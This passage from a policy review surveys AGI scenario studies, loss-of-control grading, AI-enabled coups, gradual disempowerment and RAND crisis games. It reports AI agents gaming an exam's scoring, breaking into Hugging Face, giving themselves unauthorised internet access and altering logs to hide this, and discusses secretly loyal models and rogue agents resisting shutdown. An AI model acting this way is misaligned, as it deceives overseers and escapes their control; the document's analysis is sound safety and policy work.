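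Pavel and colleagues concede that a fast follower might get most of the benefit, unless it lacks the computing power to use what it has copied. In an earlier set of scenarios, *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (2023), Pavel, Ke and colleagues reported that the experts they consulted thought China was very unlikely to make a major breakthrough but might be better at putting existing AI to use. If so, China could gain power from AGI without winning the race to build it. In the Authoritarian Advantage scenario, China gains power partly in this way, by leading in commercial use and adoption.

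Military advantage could come much faster. A government with the equivalent of a million excellent programmers might find weaknesses in its enemy's networks faster than the enemy could repair them. But it would have to trust an untested weapon to work the first time against an opponent with nuclear missiles. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring some military advantage but thinks people can easily overstate both that advantage and the benefit of being first.

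The belief that the first mover will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage can do harm even if it is wrong. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that this belief is what makes an all-out race dangerous. They want the US to make its AI industry more resilient, much as the nuclear powers steadied their rivalry in the Cold War. A country that can ride out an attack has less reason to strike first, and its rival gains less by attacking it.

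A state that supplies AI to others gains power over its friends as well as its enemies. In The New '90s, a country that wants the best AGI has to ask Washington. In Authoritarian Advantage, China offers surveillance systems, infrastructure and shared computing power to governments in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. Stanford REAP describes fears that a supplier could use a "kill switch" to cut off access to AI models. These fears have encouraged many countries to plan their own AI systems, but most of the plans far exceed what the countries can build. The US also depends on its allies for much of the chip supply chain.

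Companies complicate all of this because they do most AI development. Pavel and colleagues put American government spending on AI at $4.5 billion in one year, against at least $25.2 billion of private investment. According to SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), OpenAI argues in a paper that private spending on AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. Governments would get the results without being able to set the timetable. OpenAI has an interest in being thought indispensable, but private spending does far exceed government spending. In the 2023 scenarios, the American government either left AI to the companies and bought what they invented, or nationalised it. The partnership in The New '90s falls between the two, and Pavel and colleagues say little about who would prevail if the partners disagreed.

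They have also changed their view of what governments can control. In 2023 they wrote that AI lacks obvious inputs to regulate, because computing power is widely available. Two years later, several of the eight futures depend partly on chip controls. If the earlier view is right, The Wild Frontier becomes much more likely and The New '90s may be impossible.

### Five national security problems as a test

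Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, also of RAND, published a list of five problems that AGI poses for national security. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) offered the list as a way to judge the next American defence strategy. The list can also show what the eight futures leave out.

| Problem | What it means | Futures that cover it | What they leave out |
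|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | AGI suddenly provides a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that prevents any cyber retaliation | The New '90s and Mushroom Cloud Computing, in part | Anyone using such a weapon |
| Systemic shifts | AGI changes what makes a country strong | Both American successes, Cold War 2, Authoritarian Advantage | Most countries other than the US and China |
| Empowered non-experts | AGI guides amateurs through making dangerous weapons | The Wild Frontier | An attack by amateurs when only a few actors have AGI |
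| Artificial entities | AGI acts independently and may resist being switched off | The AGI Coup and, in part, The Wild Frontier | A loss of control that ruins one country and spares its rival |
| Instability | The race itself leads to conflict | Cold War 2, The Corked Bottle, Mushroom Cloud Computing | How a war would go, or end |

Every problem appears in at least one of the eight futures, but this is unsurprising because colleagues at the same institute wrote both lists within months of each other. It is more informative that wonder weapons get the least attention. In The New '90s, AI favours attackers, but the US never has to decide whether to attack. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China acts on a fear of being left behind that may or may not be justified. Mitre himself points out that in past military innovation, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it. Wonder weapons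 may therefore be the right problem to neglect, though a defence ministry would still want to know what to do if that judgement were wrong.

The futures also tend to separate rivalry between states from loss of control over AGI. The New '90s has a decisive lead and obedient AGI, while The AGI Coup has disobedient AGI and hardly mentions the rivalry between states. A government could easily face both problems, for example if it wanted to use an AGI against an enemy while its engineers suspected the system of hiding its goals. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* is in a similar position, and none of RAND's eight futures would prepare officials for it.

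Other countries get little attention in either list. Pavel and colleagues considered a further outcome in which the United States and its rivals both gain power over everyone else, but merged it into the first two columns because one side usually gains more. That outcome may matter most for countries such as Brazil or Indonesia.

### Four phases of US–China competition

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines how the United States and China would compete if AGI were imminent or already existed. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank with close links to government. The paper follows the rivalry through four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it.

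Several of RAND's futures fit into this sequence. The Corked Bottle prolongs the first phase, Mushroom Cloud Computing is what might go wrong in the second, The New '90s is a version of the third, and Cold War 2 is a version of the fourth. Seen this way, one future could lead to another. An American monopoly might last three years and then turn into Cold War 2, so a government that prepared only for the monopoly would be unprepared for what followed. The Wild Frontier doesn't fit because the phases involve only two states.

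CNAS lists five ways AGI could shift power: growth, new military capabilities, later political effects, influence over the world's information, and large-scale misalignment or loss of control. RAND mentions influence over information mostly as disinformation inside the US. By including loss of control in its list, CNAS treats it as something that can change the balance of power between two countries, whereas in RAND's grid it weakens both.

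The two also differ on how automatically AGI would benefit the country that builds it. RAND deliberately chose futures in which AGI has very large effects. CNAS argues that building AGI wouldn't by itself make either country dominant. The country would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and this might not always work. CNAS also doubts that China is racing toward AGI in the way Americans imagine. It says AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and might never do so. If that is right, the two-sided race in Cold War 2 partly reflects Americans projecting their own priorities onto China.

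Some of the nine recommendations would help in almost any future, such as tracking the inputs to AGI, opening diplomatic channels with China and cushioning the effects on society. Others are much riskier. CNAS wants the US to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes passages on sabotage by cyberattack and, as a last resort, by missiles and bombs, which Stokes calls the most dangerous option. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, replied that the global digital order would collapse if any country's computers or power grids could become a "strategic threat".

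A more practical objection is that a government can't strike just before its rival gets AGI unless it knows when that will be. CNAS itself accepts that AGI may not arrive at a definite, observable moment, and that the phases may then blur together. If American intelligence reviewed the question every year and had a 5 per cent chance each time of wrongly concluding that China was about to get AGI, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be about 40 per cent.

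### Whether centralisation makes the world safer

Many of RAND's interviewees thought that a few AGI systems would be easier to govern than many, because each additional owner might misuse theirs. Pavel and colleagues think the degree of centralisation strongly affects what happens, but they don't conclude that centralisation is safer overall, and their centralised futures include both the war and the coup.

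CNAS gives less weight to a monopoly on AGI, since the country that holds it may fail to turn it into power. RAND's interviewees see the spread of the technology to a second owner mainly as another risk, but CNAS would have Washington create a second owner if China were first, by stealing the technology if necessary. This implies that an American monopoly is more acceptable than a Chinese one, which CNAS would try to break. The policy would also put the United States in China's position in RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario, where China considers force because it fears falling behind for good.

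Anthropic argues more directly for an American lead, saying that the US and its allies could secure one of 12 to 24 months by 2028 and that this would also help them engage with Chinese experts on safety. Anthropic would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, and its argument is hard to reconcile with Friedman's objection to Plan A, that Beijing would see a decisive American lead as containment. Sarah Kreps, writing in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that faster development could even make relations between the powers more stable. Resilience, as Frelinger and Mueller describe it, seems a better aim than either an American lead or faster development, because it helps no matter which country is ahead.

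"Centralised" can mean that there are few developers or that only one country is in control. Having fewer developers leaves criminals fewer places to steal a model from, while control by one country alarms its rivals. A government could limit the number of developers and still share control with other countries, and some of RAND's interviewees favoured doing this through a single international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. RAND's 2023 scenarios included an international consortium of governments and companies. The 2025 grid has no column for one because the United States and its rivals do not share the gains in any of its four outcomes.

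## How control is lost to AI systems, to a small group, or by gradual delegation

RAND did not specify how the systems in its AGI Coup future would take power, but other researchers have studied how people could lose control. Control can pass to AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, to a few people whose AI obeys them, or to nobody in particular, as people hand over one decision after another to AI.

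### Twelve scenarios from 130 works

Definitions of loss of control differ so much that Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) turned to scenarios describing it. For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, which Apollo Research published that November, they reviewed 130 academic papers, think tank reports and government documents. They excluded passages that didn't explain in detail how an AI system would bring about the outcome, then kept the 40 scenarios that at least one of four definitions would count as loss of control. The definitions came from the EU's code of practice for AI developers, a bill in the US Senate, the International AI Safety Report and an expert consensus reached in Singapore.

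The last filter kept only the scenarios whose outcomes were specific enough to price, which left 12. Four end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the failure of critical infrastructure. The other four end in a war, a huge theft by hacking, an economic collapse and a rise in anxiety disorders.

These 12 come from only eight works, two of which supply half of them. The review also covered RAND's eight futures, the Centre for Future Generations' storylines and the four scenarios by Kilian and colleagues, but none of these is among the 12. *AI 2027* is included because of the ending in which AI kills nearly everyone. The harm from a company becoming too important to regulate is presumably harder to estimate than the harm from a pandemic, so the selection reflects what researchers can estimate as well as what they fear.

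### Three grades and one dollar figure

Stix and colleagues grade scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm while it is unfolding, both by preventing the AI system from doing more damage and by halting whatever it has already set off. It does not include how hard the damage is to repair afterwards.

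| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that is fairly easy to stop | An AI agent buys something when its user asked it only to find the cheapest option |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, perhaps at a very high cost | AI systems steal $3 billion, or cause months of blackouts |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, which nobody can ever reverse | Human extinction |

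Stix and colleagues set the line between a deviation and a bounded loss of control at a cost of about $1.4 billion. They took the figure from a 2011 decision by the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies to count a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. That was the highest of the agencies' economic thresholds, compared with $100 million for earthquakes and floods.

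Each scenario's cost is converted into a score for graphing, using the formula 100 × log(cost) ÷ log($550 trillion). A tenfold increase in cost adds nearly 7 points, and a cost of $1.4 billion scores 62. The same score is used for both severity and persistence, on the argument that worse disasters and longer ones both cost more. Research on blackouts, heatwaves and banking crises supports the link between duration and cost.

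Some of the dollar values assigned to harms are necessarily strange. The figure for extinction is the average of the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and an older estimate of $600 trillion. The older estimate values a life at $50,000, which implies 12 billion people, about 50% more than are alive today. The figure for a rise in anxiety, which an AI email assistant causes by gradually making people distrust each other, is about $6.3 billion a year. It is based on the assumption that 2.74 million more American adults develop a disorder, at $2,305 each in medical costs.

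Eight of the 12 scenarios are graded "bounded", but the grade is so wide that an official can learn little from it. It covers both that $3 billion theft and a plague that kills at least 2 billion people and costs 40,000 times as much.

### A three-month blackout

In one infrastructure scenario, from an essay by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, American utilities give AI systems extensive control over the electricity grid, but the systems optimise for the wrong target. They impose blackouts to balance supply and demand. People respond by buying batteries, which increases demand, so the systems restrict battery production. By 2028 some of them block human intervention altogether. Countries eventually remove AI from critical infrastructure, but public services have deteriorated and there is unrest.

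The story doesn't give the size of the blackouts, so Stix and colleagues assume that 5 to 15 per cent of demand in the United States and the EU goes unmet for three months. They multiply the missing electricity by an estimate of what each megawatt-hour is worth to customers who lose it.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demand unmet | 5% | 15% |
| Missing electricity, EU | 33.8 TWh | 101.25 TWh |
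| Missing electricity, US | 48.24 TWh | 144.72 TWh |
| Missing electricity, total | 82.04 TWh | 245.97 TWh |
| Cost of each missing MWh | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Total cost | $0.82 trillion | $3.69 trillion |

The average is about $2.26 trillion, which scores 84 on both scales. The Playbook misprints the low estimate as $0.82 billion, which is below the threshold, so a reader who relied on it would think that a three-month blackout on two continents might be only a deviation.

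The cost per megawatt-hour is based on outages of 8 to 16 hours. Over three months, factories could move work to times when they had power, which would lower the cost, while hospitals might run out of fuel for their generators, which would raise it. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the unrest. But even very large errors would not change the grade. The US and the EU together use about 750,000 MWh an hour, so a 5 per cent shortfall would cost about $375 million an hour at the lower price. The total would pass $1.4 billion in less than four hours.

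### What the single figure hides

The Playbook's main weakness is that it uses one number for both scales. For example, an AI trading system might lose $2 billion in ten minutes before somebody switches it off, while another system might steal $2 billion over five years because nobody can remove it from the banks' computers. Both would get the same score for persistence, although a regulator would be far more worried about the second.

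Stix and colleagues accept that money is an imperfect measure, but reply that severity and persistence are roughly equivalent in the 12 scenarios they plotted. They call for research on cases where the two diverge. That is a fair defence of the graph, but officials would want to grade new incidents, which may not follow the same pattern. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, avoids the problem by separating cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. Where it would be impossible, he wants governments to invest immediately in limiting what an AI system could attack.

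The Playbook's lower boundary is also open to question. Because none of the 12 scenarios costs less than $1.4 billion, Stix and colleagues infer that researchers don't count smaller events as loss of control. But small cases may be missing mainly because they seem less worth writing about. Few people would write a scenario about an AI system deleting a company's database, for example, because that has already happened.

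### Grading the break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of the grades. OpenAI had set its agents a cybersecurity exam, and the experts who built it suspected that a few of the problems were impossible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board were among the hardest 22 per cent. The agents soon found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to make the scoring system accept those answers, and altered records of their actions to hide what they had done.

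The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. It had also missed several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The Playbook appeared eight months before the attack, so any grade is inferred from published accounts and is not Apollo Research's own. The attack was probably a deviation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company then closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. The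 agents also reached other organisations' systems, and the full cost is uncertain. But even 1,000 specialists working on the clean-up for a year at $300,000 each would have cost $300 million, about a fifth of the threshold.

Persistence is harder to judge. The agents seem to have been fairly easy to contain once people understood what was happening, but for about a week OpenAI didn't know there was anything to contain. A score based on cost misses that delay because it happened to cost little. The same delay could have been disastrous if the agents had broken into a hospital or a bank.

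Other frameworks make the incident look more serious. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* compares the incident with a list of warning signs and finds at least two: the system acquired resources without authorisation and applied a goal where its developers didn't want it. The International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control would still exclude the attack, because it covers only cases with no clear path to regaining control. But Stix and colleagues allow that some deviations may be early warnings of something much worse, and this one is a strong candidate.

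### Living with a state of vulnerability

An organisation can be in danger before it loses control of an AI system. Stix and colleagues use the term "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which an AI system either has enough ability, resources and authority to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong, or could get them without further human help.

Loss of control could start with an ordinary malfunction as well as with misalignment, so solving alignment would reduce the danger without removing it. Users of some early language models found that a rare string of letters made the models behave oddly. When someone asked what the string referred to, a model explained the word "distribute". It wasn't pursuing a hidden goal, and the mistake was harmless because the model could only write text. A similarly unpredictable mistake by a system that ran power stations could leave a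 city without electricity.

People can create the vulnerability, as the utilities do in the blackout scenario. An AI system can also create it by getting around its limits. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did this on a small scale when they gave themselves internet access they were not meant to have.

As an immediate step, the Playbook advises organisations to limit where they use AI, what tools it can reach and what it may do with them. In its example, an AI system that manages someone's email doesn't need internet access to write replies, and it can archive messages instead of deleting them, so mistakes are easier to undo. The user can also restrict it to one folder so that it can't attach a private file by accident. Stix and colleagues treat infrastructure, the armed forces and AI research as especially risky places to use AI. Apollo Research later covered automated AI research in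 *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026).

They expect competition to gradually remove these limits, because a more capable assistant is worth more. They argue that most paths then eventually lead to a loss of control, since nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction.

The word "eventually" is the weak point in this argument, because the yearly risk could fall over time. A constant yearly risk mounts up, as in Katzke's example, but if the risk were 1 per cent in the first year and halved every year after that, the total would stay below 2 per cent forever. Society could then live with the vulnerability indefinitely. The Playbook responds that the risk won't fall steadily, because each new model, tool or use changes it again. Stix and colleagues don't estimate the size of the risk, so their argument justifies permanent monitoring and emergency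 plans but can't show how urgent they are.

### Why a coup might need fewer people

An AI system could help end a democracy without malfunctioning, if it obeyed the wrong person. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. It focuses on systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Forethought, the research group that published the report, says that the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that established democracies are also at risk.

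*AI-enabled coups* starts its argument by pointing out that even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. Suppose a plot needs the cooperation of 100 officers, and each has a 95 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to about 77 per cent.

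Human officers don't decide independently, since one refusal may encourage others. A thousand copies of the same AI model are even less independent, and will probably all obey an illegal order or all refuse it. Whether the army obeys may then depend on a decision that a few engineers made during training.

Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would make such a coup easier. First, AI workers may be loyal to the head of an institution instead of to the institution or the law. A president who replaced public prosecutors with such systems could order them to charge his opponents, and nobody would resign in protest. Second, a system may have a secret loyalty, where it appears to serve its users but actually serves someone who tampered with its training. It might behave perfectly for years, until that person needed it. Third, if a few officials or executives have exclusive access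 to the most capable AI, they can build up their power before anybody else has the means to resist.

### Three routes to power

Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, describes three ways to seize power with AI. In a military coup, plotters turn the existing armed forces against the government, for instance by building a secret loyalty into the AI that controls military drones. Plotters could also build their own forces, as a company with automated factories might. In the third, which Davidson calls autocratisation, an elected leader uses AI to dismantle the courts, the legislature and other checks on power.

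Building a private army looks the hardest to hide because it takes factories and weapons, and the government could act before the army was ready. Autocratisation may need the least new technology because the leader already has legal authority over the police and the civil service. It could also happen gradually enough that no single step looks like a coup, so someone watching only for a military takeover would miss it.

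To make coups harder, Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with several parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Whether several AI suppliers are safer than one depends on how a government uses them. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being secretly loyal to the same plotter. If a coup needs all three, the plotter has a 0.1 per cent chance of having them. If any one is enough, the chance is about 27 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single supplier. Governments would therefore have to divide the work so that each system could block the others but none could seize power alone.

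### Would the plotter keep control?

The most important objection is that AI capable of taking over a country for someone might take it over for itself. Planners could then concentrate on misalignment, and a human plotter who seized power first might at least keep AI from doing so. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup attempt would more likely make it much easier for misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotter has to trust AI to carry out the coup and can't easily use people to supervise it at the same time. If the AI handed the country to the plotter anyway, that would at least be evidence that alignment was working.

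This reply is persuasive because someone planning a coup can't get outside help without revealing the plan. A company that suspects its AI of deception can bring in outside researchers, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Preventing coups and preventing AI takeovers therefore often call for the same measures, such as independent checks on how developers train their models.

Another objection is that the defenders would have AI too. That would help if both sides had equally good systems, which is why Davidson and colleagues worry about exclusive access. If automated research puts one developer a year ahead, a parliament using last year's model may be no better protected than one with no AI. The threat is smaller where access is as wide as in the UK's Open Frontier scenario.

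### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control gradually, without a rebellion by AI or a plot by a small group. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need people to function. A company has to treat its workers well enough to keep them, and a government needs people to pay taxes and staff its offices. If AI can do all of this better and more cheaply, that second source of influence disappears.

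In the economy, AI replaces workers first and then the managers who decide what to produce and where to invest. A company that keeps people in charge is slower than its competitors, so it loses customers even if its owners would prefer to employ people. Each replacement makes sense to the company making it. No system has to become hostile for this to happen, and Kulveit and colleagues think human influence could disappear without any single transformative advance in AI.

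Culture changes because AI produces more and more of what people read, watch and listen to. Until now, ideas have needed people to create them and pass them on, so ideas that harmed their followers too quickly have tended to die out. AI systems could spread an idea because it held people's attention, even if it made them lonely or easy to manipulate.

The state becomes more efficient and less answerable. Suppose a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike threatens more than half its income and stops the trains, so ministers have to negotiate. If AI companies later pay 90 per cent of all taxes and machines run the trains, ministers can wait for a strike to end. Elections may continue, but voters have less power to make a government accept the result.

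Problems in one of these areas make it harder to use another to fix them. Voters might want to tax AI companies and share the money, but the companies could use their wealth to lobby against the tax, and AI-written news might persuade voters to oppose it. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in an existential catastrophe, and that preventing it would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and much new research.

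*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the economic part to a flowchart in which AI becomes capable, companies adopt it widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford what they need to survive. A generous payment to every citizen, like the dividend in *AI 2040*, would prevent the last step but wouldn't restore people's influence.

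The Playbook's method can't detect disempowerment because it estimates economic harm. If output doubled while people lost all say in how society used it, the estimate would show an improvement. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of their scope because it is so uncertain, and they list how to measure it as an open question.

### Whether people would let it happen

The main criticism of gradual scenarios is that people would fight back. In a sociological critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. For example, workers who lose their jobs also lose influence, which makes it easier to replace more of them. The scenarios leave out feedback that would slow this process, such as strikes, new political parties and bans, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička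 argues that this treats technology as if it decided the course of history.

He adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs in 2032 might likewise strike in 2028. Jedlička calls a sudden upheaval of this kind a "social singularity". It is caused by the anticipation of very advanced AI, so it could come before the technology. It could also send events in a direction that no one would predict by extrapolating current trends.

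*Gradual Disempowerment* contains a partial reply to Jedlička. Kulveit and colleagues describe where current incentives lead if nobody changes them, and call for the kind of organised response that Jedlička expects. Their argument also gives reason to doubt that late resistance would work, because strikes and tax revolts are effective only while institutions need people's work and money.

The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. If AI did 10 per cent of the work in an economy, a union could still halt the economy, but few workers might see a reason to strike. At 90 per cent, everyone would see the reason, but a strike would achieve little. Jedlička's point about expectations is the most hopeful part of his critique, since it suggests people might act while they still have something to withhold. He doesn't promise that the result would be peaceful. Scenario writers could usefully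 add a serious conflict over AI that begins before the most capable systems exist.

### Which failures the scenario sets contain

One of these failures can make another more likely. An army that has gradually replaced its officers with AI has fewer people who could refuse to take part in a coup, and a government that has delegated most of its decisions to AI may not notice when the systems start to pursue goals of their own. A policy that addresses only one failure could make another worse. For example, putting all advanced AI under a single government office might make it easier to supervise but also easier for one person to seize.

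Most of the scenario sets that cover a failure of control focus on AI systems escaping it. None has an outright coup by a small group as a main outcome, although several include companies or officials who gain great power by legal or economic means.

| Scenario set | Control lost to AI systems | Power passes to a small group | Gradual delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD matrix, 2024 | No | Only as a topic for discussion | No |
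| OECD paths to 2030 | No | No | In part: people supervise less as AI improves |
| Kilian and colleagues | Yes: Emergence and Shadow Intelligent Networks | In part: companies outgrow governments in Accelerating Change | Only as part of a general class of structural risks |
| UK AI Scenarios 2030, 2026 set | Yes: Take-Off, and at times Open Frontier | In part: an American partnership controls access in Take-Off | Yes: Transformation Economy |
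| Centre for Future Generations | Yes: Loss of Control | In part: companies can block laws in Silicon Blackmail | Yes: both endings of Take-off |
| *AI 2027* | Yes: the race ending | In part: a committee controls AI in the slowdown ending | In part: officials come to rely on AI advice |
| *AI 2040* | No: the plan aims to prevent it | No: shared access and open research aim to prevent it | A risk: most people stop working and live on a dividend |
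| RAND's eight futures | Yes: The AGI Coup | No | In part: AGI becomes too essential to switch off in The AGI Coup |

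## Crisis games at RAND and a security workshop in Canada

In a crisis game, the designer decides what goes wrong and the players work out a response, whereas a scenario writer decides both. RAND, which also wrote the eight AGI futures, has run such games since at least spring 2025 to find out what governments would lack if they lost control of AI systems or if AI disrupted the economy. In Canada, officials and outside experts tried a slower format, a one-day workshop on five written scenarios.

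### The "Day After" method

RAND's games form a series called Infinite Potential. They use RAND's earlier "Day After" method, in which players deal with a crisis that is already under way. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the choice in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They think the effects of AGI are too large and uncertain for the American government to handle mainly by making policy in advance. They think it will more likely make policy in response to particular crises, so it helps to learn beforehand what officials would need.

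A game lasts two hours, requires no preparation and usually has 10 to 16 players. In many of the games, the players act as members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the president, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each player represents an assigned department but doesn't have to imitate its real head. The designers set the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present.

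In the first turn, an expert briefs the players, who ask questions, discuss options drawn up by their fictional staff and recommend an immediate response. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players consider what to do over a longer period. The facilitator then asks them to reassess their earlier decisions. Some groups also work backward from the crisis, a method called backcasting, to find steps that would have prevented it or limited the damage.

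A notetaker records which questions players had to settle, which capabilities they wanted and which "playbooks", or prepared plans, they wished they had. The notes include needs that players only implied. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs.

Rich Girven of RAND reported in autumn 2025 that the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, for more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour game. He described the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) presents the first results. In that scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and an American company claims to have AGI already and asks Washington for help. According to Girven, a need for a credible way to check technical claims came up across six runs. Officials who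 couldn't check the company's claim would have to rely on it when deciding how to respond to China, even though the company wanted their support.

### Twenty-six games about losing control

RAND's study of loss of control drew on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. The games used five scenarios: European Energy, Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula, Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society. In each scenario, AGI advances faster than institutions can govern it, and players work out how to get through a period in which public trust, the economy and technical control might all fail. Philanthropic donors, including Good Ventures and Founders Pledge, helped pay for the work. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

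Robot Insurgency, an earlier scenario that is not one of the five, shows in detail how players handle an AI system that nobody controls. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025.

The game opens with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

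All four groups had trouble with that question, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China had done it, players would treat it as an act of war and prepare to forestall a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, players would want China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks. Suppose intelligence agencies put the chance that China was responsible at 40 per cent, terrorists at 30 and a rogue AI at 30. A president who acted on the most likely answer would have a 60 per cent chance of choosing the wrong response.

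Players therefore looked for steps that would be worth taking no matter who was to blame. They would strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Because they were uncertain about further attacks, they leaned towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones.

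The players got stuck again when they tried to switch machines off. They wanted to shut down only the riskiest systems, but didn't know which those were or whether the government could organise a shutdown on that scale. For infrastructure, they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, but that list doesn't show which individual facilities, such as pumping stations, to disconnect first. The government would also need the cooperation of the companies that make and run the machines, some of them foreign. An attacker who controls a robot's software might block a command to switch it off, so some players wanted physical switches. Two groups discussed how building such switches into large numbers of products would affect security and civil rights.

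A week later in the story, investigators confirm that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Every group wanted to counterattack, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Players also wanted to understand the AI's motives better so they could try to communicate with it. Some would have asked the public to destroy dangerous machines, but others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. Most of what they asked for is therefore useful only if a government has it before the crisis.

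| What players asked for | What they wanted it for | Groups that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid analysis of AI systems and attacks | To find out who or what is responsible, and whether it was an accident | All four |
| Targeted shutdowns, planned with companies | To stop the riskiest machines without stopping everything | All four |
| Means to counterattack | To isolate or destroy rogue agents | All four |
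| Backups for finance, food and health care | To restart services that the agents have compromised | All four |
| Diplomatic channels, including one to China | To coordinate within days | All four |
| A plan to keep AI research going | To develop AI for cyber defence during an attack | All four |
| Public messaging | To prevent panic and guide people who want to help | Two |
| Secure communications | To coordinate when the agents may control ordinary networks | One |
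| Ways to deter other states | To stop them exploiting the crisis | Number not given |
| Rules of engagement | To decide in advance what force officials may use against an AI | Number not given |

Most of these would also help against human attackers, so a government could justify them without believing in rogue AI. The plan for AI research is harder to fit with the rest, because officials would be closing some data centres where AI agents might be running while asking others to build new AI as fast as possible. They would need a reliable way to tell the two groups apart.

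Later events support the concern about finding the culprit. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, roughly as long as the investigators take in the game. The American and Chinese governments have since agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which is close to what players wanted, though the games may not have influenced the agreement.

### Europe and the economy

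RAND reports separately on 17 games that it ran between October 2025 and February 2026, either in Europe or with a European setting. Players considered what Europe would need, a different problem from advising an American president. Most leading AI companies are American, so a European minister who wanted to inspect or switch off a system might need permission from a foreign company, and perhaps from a foreign government.

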